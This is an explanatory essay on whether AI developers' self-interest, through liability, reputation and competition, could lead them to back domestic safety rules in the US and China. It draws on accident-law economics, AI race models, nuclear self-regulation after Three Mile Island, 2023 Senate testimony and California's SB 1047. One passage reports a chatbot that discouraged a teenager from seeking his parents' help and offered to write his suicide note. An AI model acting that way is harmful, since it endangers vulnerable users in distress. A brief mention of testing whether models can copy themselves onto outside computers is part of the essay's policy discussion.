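# Whether AI developers' self-interest can lead to domestic safety rules in the United States and China

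## The claim, and the terms needed to follow it

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes 64.5% of the 2024 entries in a list of notable AI models to the United States and 24.2% to China. The research group Epoch AI keeps the list. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which can do tasks ranging from writing software to answering medical questions.

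Those models can also do harm, such as by helping a criminal run a fraud or giving bad advice to someone in distress, and researchers cannot yet guarantee that a model will behave as its developer intended. Officials in both countries have therefore written or proposed safety rules, which are binding legal duties to test, disclose, restrict or secure an AI system to prevent harm. American opponents of such rules often object that they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

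One reply to that objection does not rely on trust between the two governments, or on developers being unusually public-spirited. It goes like this:

1. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI system falls in the developer's own country.
2. Some of that cost returns to the developer through liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused), lost customers and political backlash.
3. A rule that also binds domestic rivals makes safety cheaper than it would be for one company acting alone.
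4. So the developer has a reason to favour such a rule, whatever the other country does.

### Where the harm falls, and how much of it comes back

The harm sometimes occurs in the developer's own country. In September 2025 Matthew Raine, an American father, told a US Senate hearing that before his son Adam's death, a chatbot had discouraged Adam from seeking his parents' help and had offered to write his suicide note. A participant quoted that testimony in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts. But companies sell AI systems across borders, and Bengio and colleagues point out that harm may occur outside the country where a developer built the system. The share of harm that occurs in the developer's own country is hard to measure and probably varies a lot between companies.

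A developer may lose nothing even when its AI causes harm in its own country. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on someone other than the person or company whose choice caused it. If a stranger uses an AI tool to make a fake sexual image of a woman, she bears the harm, and the company that built the tool may never hear of it. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, which describes much of the harm from AI.

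It matters who gets hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that injure a product's own buyers from accidents that injure bystanders. Buyers can take their money elsewhere, so the market adds to whatever pressure the courts apply. Bystanders have no purchase to withdraw. Trout concludes that market discipline is weakest for catastrophic accidents to outsiders, which are also the accidents that most worry people who want safety rules. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and argues for compulsory insurance.)

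Political backlash can affect a developer even if it loses no customers. One participant in the expert study expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, because of the public and regulatory reaction. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) makes the same comparison to the nuclear industry. Such an accident would also hurt companies that had no part in it, since the public may stop trusting the whole industry. Trout treats this shared reputation as a collective action problem, because each company benefits from the others' caution and would like to leave it to them.

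How much a developer pays through the courts depends on the type of liability. Under fault liability, which American lawyers call negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court held a search platform liable for defamation after the platform combined false AI-generated text with a man's photograph. A defendant can be at fault only if it had a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable for its model's false output. The court found that the provider had met its duty of care by using common industry techniques to improve accuracy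 and by warning users that answers might be wrong.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm however careful it was. Under such a rule, the Hangzhou provider would have lost if the user had proved harm. American courts have long applied strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, weighs it against negligence for frontier AI. The choice matters here because strict liability makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Under fault liability, a developer pays only for harm caused by its carelessness, and the victim has to prove that carelessness, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the records.

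Neither type helps much if the company cannot pay. A Lawfare essay that proposes joint liability for frontier companies lists this "judgment-proof" problem and the race between developers among the reasons these companies underinvest in safety.

### Why a shared rule can cost less than acting alone

Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra month of testing costs a developer $10 million in staff and computing, plus $40 million in business lost when impatient customers go to a rival that has already released its model. The testing saves $30 million in expected lawsuits and lost trust. A developer that tests alone ends up $20 million worse off, so it skips the testing. Now suppose the law makes every domestic rival wait too, and impatient customers have no other supplier. The developer no longer loses the $40 million. The same $30 million saving now exceeds the cost of testing, and the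 developer comes out $20 million ahead.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports the claim that a shared rule can benefit companies. In its mathematical model, well-placed standards leave every regulated company better off, though those companies are the creator of an AI model and the specialists who adapt it, rather than two rival developers. A shared rule may also provide a benefit that no company can secure alone, because it lowers the chance that another company's accident will ruin the industry's reputation.

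The developer may also lose business to foreign rivals that the rule does not cover. If they take $15 million, the developer still gains $5 million. If they take $25 million, it loses $5 million and should oppose the rule. So "whatever the other country does" is too strong, because the claim holds only while the developer gains more from safety than it loses to unregulated foreign rivals.

Self-interest also limits how strict a rule a developer will want. If the month of testing spares society $100 million of harm, but the developer would have borne only $30 million of it, the developer will want a rule only as strict as $30 million of harm justifies, so it can sincerely favour regulation and still lobby for less of it than the public needs.

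### Taking care, backing a rule, and giving up ground

People who discuss developers' incentives often confuse three attitudes. A company may be willing to take precautions on its own, such as testing a model longer than the law requires. It may favour a rule that makes every developer in its country do the same. Or it may favour such a rule even though it would lose business to foreign rivals. In the example above, the developer would refuse to test alone but would welcome the domestic rule. If foreign rivals were exempt, its support would depend on how many customers they took.

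A company's careful conduct is weak evidence that it supports regulation. A careful company may still oppose rules, perhaps because it thinks officials will write them badly or because its reputation for caution would no longer be a selling point if every company had to follow the same rules.

Some writers think safety rules would cause developers to lose very little ground to foreign rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety work on the race is negligible, so small that even its direction is uncertain. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply, summarises the numbers behind this argument: safety rules add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States has roughly ten times China's computing power. If that is right, a developer gives up little by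 accepting a rule that leaves Chinese companies free. But rules can also delay releases, and a three-month delay could hurt a company far more than a 2% increase in training costs.

A company's interest also differs from its country's. A government has reason to care about its own security, and about harm to bystanders whether or not anyone sues. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that each country can reduce AI risks for its own sake regardless of what the other does, and that decisions made inside each country will matter most. This argument is about governments, and it could be correct even if every developer lobbied against the resulting rules.

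Companies have a motive to blur the difference. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the head of an industry group who defended a proposed ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China". They think that without the pressure of a race, developers would take the time to test their systems, "if only to avoid liability", and that talk of a race gives companies an excuse to skip that testing. Their claim about what developers would otherwise do is a prediction, because nobody can observe how they would behave without that pressure.

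### Who makes the rules

In the United States, Congress can pass a statute that binds the whole country, but it has not passed a comprehensive AI law. States have moved first. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed a broad AI law in 2026. Federal agencies carry out statutes and presidential orders, but so far their checks on frontier models depend on developers' cooperation. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that President Trump's June 2026 order keeps that cooperation voluntary and disclaims any power to license models. Courts decide claims by people who say an AI system harmed them, and they settle conflicts between state and federal law. The balance between Congress and the states may soon shift, because the November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues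 (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still think the states may move faster than Congress.

Much of the American debate is about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Benesch explains in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* (2026) that the president cannot preempt state laws alone, because executive orders do not override state authority. The administration has instead gone to court, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Jung, 2026).

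In China the Communist Party sets the direction and government bodies write most of the rules. At a July 2026 meeting the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, called for a better system of AI governance, and the state planning ministry said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). China has no such law yet. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of a Party commission. It runs the filing system, under which a developer registers a public AI service after a security assessment. Other ministries have their own powers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026.

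Chinese courts settle liability questions that statutes leave open. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply fault liability to AI disputes unless a statute provides otherwise, and Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) predicts that documented safeguards will strengthen a company's defence. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that the court's president told the legislature that judges had allowed AI companies a "margin for error". Chinese developers can therefore expect lawsuits to make them pay for less of the harm they cause, so more of whatever discipline they face has to come from regulators and customers.

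### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the claim would be a developer lobbying for a specific binding rule that would burden its own business, because supporting "regulation" in general commits it to little. It would also help to see developers make sacrifices for safety before any law required them to, such as holding back a profitable model or giving outside testers real access. This would suggest that they bear some of the cost of harm, but would leave open whether they want their rivals bound too. Published promises are weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that there was little evidence on how well common voluntary measures work over the long term.

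Lobbying against binding rules would count against the claim, particularly when a company cites China as its main argument. Efforts to escape liability would also count against it, because liability is one of the main ways the cost is supposed to come back to developers. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reports that the technology industry praised the plan.

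Requests for a single national standard are harder to interpret. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto that state's AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that wants strong rules could make the same argument, because complying with fifty different rulebooks is expensive, but so could a company that wants no rules at all. Better evidence of a company's aims is whether it would accept a federal minimum that let states keep stricter laws, and whether it asks for the national duties to take effect before the state ones end.

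Even when a developer backs a binding rule, its motive can be unclear. Compliance has fixed costs that burden small companies more, so a large developer might support a rule to keep newcomers out. The FRONTIER Act, however, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold would exempt most small competitors, so a large company that supported the bill would have to have another motive.

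China needs different tests. Lobbying there is mostly out of public view, so an outsider can infer very little from a company's silence. Filing a model with the Cyberspace Administration is compulsory, so it doesn't show that the developer wanted the rule. Better evidence would be a Chinese developer doing costly safety work before a regulator asked for it, or pressing for a stricter standard while helping to draft one. Sheehan notes that industry experts help write China's technical standards, so they at least have the opportunity to press for stricter ones.

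## Accident law, nuclear power and early models of an AI race (1979 to 2019)

Long before modern AI, economists worked out why a company that has to pay for the harm it causes will try to prevent it, and when this incentive fails. Two kinds of failure matter for AI developers. A company may not have enough money to pay for the harm, or it may be in too much of a hurry to prevent it.

### Why paying for harm can produce enough care

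Take a company that spends x dollars on precautions. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does h dollars of harm. The expected cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

The best level of care is the x that minimizes this sum. Beyond that level, another dollar of precautions prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

If the company is strictly liable, it pays for its precautions and pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2008) explains that a company keeping its own costs down will therefore choose the level of care that is best for society. He credits the first proof to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown.

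Fault liability can lead to the same level of care as strict liability. If the court sets the required standard at the best level, meeting it is the cheapest choice, because a company that meets the standard pays nothing after an accident and one that falls short pays for all the harm. But fault liability requires more of the court, which must measure the harm, as under strict liability, and also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took. Companies that expect courts to make mistakes may take too much care to avoid being found at fault.

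The amount of harm also depends on how much of the risky activity a company carries out. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates this with drivers and pedestrians. Under fault liability, a careful driver owes nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he has no reason to consider them when he decides whether to drive. Under strict liability, every trip adds to what he can expect to pay. Shavell finds the same difference wherever courts would struggle to include some kind of conduct in a standard of care, such as research and development. A court could check whether an AI developer ran the usual tests on a model, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer should have trained the model at all.

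The 1980 article also deals with victims who are customers. If diners know how likely each restaurant is to give them food poisoning, they avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants keep clean even without liability. But if diners know only the average risk across all restaurants, they can't tell a clean restaurant from the others. Kitchens then stay dirty, because a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more.

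All this assumes that victims sue and win. If an injurer escapes liability three times out of four, Shavell proposes multiplying the damages by four, so that the expected payment again equals the expected harm.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the possible $100,000 bill like a $30,000 one. In the formula above, the injurer's assets, y, replace the harm, h, so the injurer minimises x + p(x)y. Because y is smaller than h, each precaution saves the injurer less, and the injurer takes fewer of them. Under strict liability, care falls as assets fall, and an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

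Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million. Once the plant is running, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

When companies have too few assets to pay for all the harm they could cause, fault liability gives them a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, extra care only lowers the chance that a company will have to pay, while under fault liability, a company that takes enough care owes nothing. Shavell proves that some of these companies will take the right amount of care under fault liability but too little under strict liability. Companies with very few assets take too little under both.

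A company in this position has little reason to buy insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses he would never have had to pay. A government can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell finds that this works well if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, compulsory insurance can reduce the customer's care. A utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy may skip safety inspections that it would have paid for when its own $200 million was at stake.

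Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out some companies whose activities are worth allowing. Another option is to regulate safety directly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares regulation with liability on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For an AI catastrophe, the developer's inability to pay and the difficulty of tracing the harm to its source both favour regulation. But developers usually understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability.

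### A race to be first

In these models of accident law, a company loses nothing by being slow. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which the fastest of n teams builds the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions hold it back, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

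A team that wins with a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε:

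- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level, so the team gains ε × e × safety / µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the team loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

safety = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because when teams differ a lot in capability, skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

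Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
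| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With full enmity and a lead of 0.25, the leader sets its safety level at only 0.25, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting safety to overtake it.

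However, if µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams sometimes makes disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

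In all three versions, the most capable team still wins when teams cut safety, just as it would if every team were careful. A rule requiring total safety from all teams would prevent the disasters without changing the order of finish, so every team would do at least as well with the rule as without it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements and mergers between teams for the same purpose.

The model has no courts, customers or national borders, so it can't show what happens when a rule binds only some of the teams. It also assumes that the race has a single end point. But a team whose AI fails gets nothing, and it still cuts safety because being more careful might let another team win. So in a close enough race, fear of its own ruin may not make a developer careful.

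### What competition does to ordinary incentives

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, notes that an unsafe product can lose a company customers and lead to lawsuits and harsher regulation. These consequences matter most to a company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years. If such a company were certain to be first to build an AI system, Askell and colleagues would expect it to invest in safety as far as the market, liability and regulation reward it for doing so.

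They think these rewards are weaker for AI than in other industries. Like Shavell's diners, buyers of an AI system can't judge the safety of a complex model for themselves. Developers may misjudge it too, since they don't fully understand how their models reach decisions. Much of the harm falls on outsiders. For example, a biased tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial hurts defendants, not the court that bought it. Some accidents could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. And if AI progress came in sudden leaps, one system might give its developer such a large advantage that lawsuits and customer complaints would come too late to matter.

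Competition weakens these incentives further. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its position by spending less on safety and more on speed. Its rivals fall behind, so they do the same. Once they have all cut back, their positions are roughly unchanged, but their products are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. At worst, winning the race would be barely worthwhile.

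Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually end up in a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive in established industries. On this view, companies can compete safely as long as something stops them from gaining an advantage by being careless.

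They list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates loses little if the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A well-enforced law can create some of these conditions even where trust is low. If it punishes careless companies, careful ones lose less to them and cheating is less profitable. In an early example, Microsoft called in 2018 for regulation that would require companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition technology. Askell and colleagues attribute the request to the cost of safeguards, which a company may not recover if no rule prevents misuse and the company isn't liable for it.

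Askell and colleagues' argument depends on coming first being a real advantage. They acknowledge that it may not be, since a company that enters late can build on the leader's research and face less legal uncertainty. Developers would then have less reason to race. AI companies can also generally relocate easily, which is a more serious problem for the case that developers will back domestic rules. Askell and colleagues warn that national regulation could therefore lead to competition between countries over their rules instead of more responsible development. A developer that can move abroad has less reason to accept a strict rule at home, and its threat to leave may persuade officials to weaken the rule.

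### An illustration: who gains from a testing rule

This example uses invented figures to combine the problem of limited assets with the cost of delay. A developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. Extra testing would cost $100 million and cut that chance to 0.5%. The testing would therefore reduce expected harm by $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion), so it is well worth its cost to society.

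Suppose the developer is strictly liable. If it can pay the full $50 billion, testing saves it $250 million in expected liability. If it has only $10 billion in assets, the most it can lose is $10 billion, so testing saves it 0.5% of that, or $50 million.

Testing also delays the release, which costs a developer that tests alone $300 million of business. Under a domestic rule it loses only the share, s, that goes to foreign rivals. In millions of dollars, the developer's gain from the rule is:

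- if it can pay in full: 250 − 100 − 300s = 150 − 300s
- if it has $10 billion: 50 − 100 − 300s = −50 − 300s

| Change in the developer's position ($ million) | Can pay in full | Has $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | −150 | −350 |
| Domestic rule, no business goes abroad (s = 0) | +150 | −50 |
| Domestic rule, half goes abroad (s = 0.5) | 0 | −200 |
| Domestic rule, all goes abroad (s = 1) | −150 | −350 |

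The developer that can pay in full gains from the rule whenever s is below one half, while the developer with $10 billion opposes it at any s. Foreign competition increases the second developer's losses, but it would lose $50 million even under a worldwide rule, which would leave no untested rivals to take its customers.

With these figures, a developer favours the rule only if it has more than $20 billion in assets when no business goes abroad, or more than $35 billion when a quarter of it does. Shavell treats a company's inability to pay as a reason for the government to regulate it, but that inability also gives the company a reason to oppose the regulation. The developers that most need a safety rule may therefore be the least willing to accept one.

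The result also depends on the type of liability. If courts apply fault liability and count the extra testing as reasonable care, a developer that tests owes nothing even if the accident happens, so testing removes its entire 1% chance of having to pay. That is worth $500 million to the developer that can pay in full, which would now test even if its rivals didn't. It is worth $100 million to the developer with $10 billion, exactly what the testing costs. This developer would be indifferent to the rule if no business went abroad, and would still oppose it if any did. But courts would have to reliably tell which tests a developer should have run, which is hard with a new technology.

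The illustration leaves out the industry's shared reputation, which a rule would also protect. The developer with $10 billion would support the rule if this protection were worth more than $50 million to it and little or no business went abroad. The history of American nuclear power gives some idea of how much a shared reputation can be worth.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

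American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 partly to solve this problem. As Trout describes it, the Act made clear who would be liable for an accident, required plant operators to carry insurance, and had the government cover losses beyond that insurance. Insurers pooled their money to insure the operators. The Act made the industry possible, but it also meant that operators didn't face the full cost of the worst accidents.

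In 1975 Congress required nuclear operators across the country to help pay for a major accident at any plant if the costs exceeded that plant's own insurance. Every operator now had a financial stake in the safety of every other operator's plants. But they would pay only after an accident, and they still didn't create an effective body to police one another.

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* attributes the accident to mechanical failure and human error. The public and regulators turned against the industry. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 orders for American nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and 97 cancellations, with billions of dollars lost. Utilities had begun to drop orders earlier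 in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed, so the accident doesn't explain all the cancellations, but it made nuclear power harder to sell everywhere.

Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Ellis went on to lead. A panel that President Carter had set up recommended the idea, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO inspects plants, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card. It relies mostly on peer pressure, because executives don't like to look worse than their counterparts at other companies.

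Operators face financial pressure as well as peer pressure. After the accident they also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections now affect its premium. This comes close to meeting Shavell's condition for compulsory insurance to work, which is that the insurer can see how careful its customers are and charge them accordingly.

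Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A report for the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reviewed actual accidents, and the insurers' estimate proved more accurate.

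The political scientist Rees wrote the classic account of the industry's change, *Hostages of Each Other*, drawing on well over a hundred interviews. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and presents INPO as a powerful force in changing them. The title refers to the operators' realisation after 1979 that each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. A well-run company therefore had to care about how other companies ran their plants.

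Companies that depend on a shared reputation can protect it by hiding what went wrong as well as by preventing accidents. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, the companies then settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

Chemical companies faced a similar problem after gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports research which found that, in the days after an accident, shares fell at other companies with related operations, no matter who was at fault. These losses became much smaller after the industry started its own safety programme, Responsible Care. One of the researchers, King, calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective".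 The findings show that a shared reputation has financial value, but investors may have felt reassured without the plants becoming any safer.

#### Why the precedent is limited

The nuclear industry acted only after the accident at Three Mile Island, even though its operators already had a financial reason to watch one another. Under the 1975 law, they would all have had to pay for a disaster at any one plant. Trout takes this as a warning that making AI developers jointly liable after a catastrophe may not get them to cooperate before one. The commentator Devanney gives more weight to the law, and thinks the accident made operators realise that the law had already made them each other's insurers. An AI industry that followed the same path would act only after a serious accident, which might do far more damage than Three Mile Island did.

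The operators also had less to lose by cooperating than AI developers do. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials had to approve, and a foreign nuclear plant couldn't take their customers. In the illustration above, s would have been close to zero. A utility also gained little from running its reactors a few months before a rival. So even if fear for a shared reputation was strong enough to change the nuclear industry, it may not be strong enough where companies compete to release a product first.

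INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which can take away a plant's licence, and has used the regulator's power when peer pressure failed. In one case, which Trout takes from Rees's book, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future government regulation the most obvious pressure on companies to regulate themselves. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that companies will police one another to fend off regulators than that they will ask for binding rules.

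The NRC's own record is open to dispute. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement until a Republican Congress began to push back in the 1990s. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, found that some safety issues the NRC had marked as high priority had stayed open for nearly 20 years. If the watchdog is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the improvements, though the NRC could still threaten a licence even when it was slow to fix a problem.

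Officials who wanted to copy INPO saw it as a supplement to government regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

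## American developers ask for regulation and resist liability (2023 and 2024)

American nuclear operators organised themselves only after Three Mile Island, but the leaders of some American AI companies asked for binding rules in 2023, before any comparable accident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, six months after the company released ChatGPT, that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

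### A licence and eight promises

When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability, and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass set safety tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves onto outside computers. Independent experts would check the results. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was less definite, asking for "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". The difference matters because an agency can refuse a licence but may only learn from registration that a model exists.

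Altman was even vaguer about liability. When Durbin asked what should replace the legal immunity that Congress had given internet platforms, Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer and that users bear some responsibility too. Senator Josh Hawley thought an agency would end up under the industry's control and suggested a federal right to sue instead. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. Another witness, the AI scientist Gary Marcus, objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

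IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. She said IBM had argued publicly for making liability depend on reasonable care. She wanted regulation for a commercial reason. IBM sells to other businesses, and she called trust its "license to operate".

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to:

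- have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated images and sound
- publish reports on what new models can and can't safely do
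- give priority to research on harms such as bias
- build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these promises were to do things the companies already had reason to do. A developer already wants to protect its most valuable property from theft, and the last promise was to build more AI. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so nobody had to retest GPT-4. The document set no penalty for breaking a promise. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. They had accepted that rules might come, but hadn't said which ones they would support.

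### The charge that big companies wanted to burden small ones

Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He feared rules that would do little for safety but be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it".

Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs," a term Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. In a hypothetical example, a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year in staff and paperwork. A company with 100 million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while a start-up with one million pays $20. If the start-up closes and half its customers move to the large company, each bringing $60 a year in profit, the large company gains $30 million a year. After subtracting the cost of the rule, its annual profit is $10 million higher, even if the rule prevents no harm.

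Altman answered that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leaders. He didn't want to slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects. He suggested lighter rules for developers below a threshold based on computing power, or preferably on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents.

A threshold answers much of the charge, since the start-up in the example above would no longer pay the $20 million. But a start-up would need a licence just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders, who would already have theirs. A licence could also be harder to get for an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Altman's proposal would have placed burdens on OpenAI too, including the risk of losing its licence, so it's hard to explain as capture alone, though it could still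 have protected OpenAI's position.

He also told the senators that regulation might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". His support for rules was therefore conditional from the start, and he didn't say how much of a slowdown he would accept.

### What California's SB 1047 required

The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that many industries tell Congress "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules". The first serious test of whether AI developers were different was SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Both chambers of the legislature passed it that August.

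The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered a modified version of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027, but the cost thresholds, which were far above what most start-ups would have spent, would have risen only with inflation.

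The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

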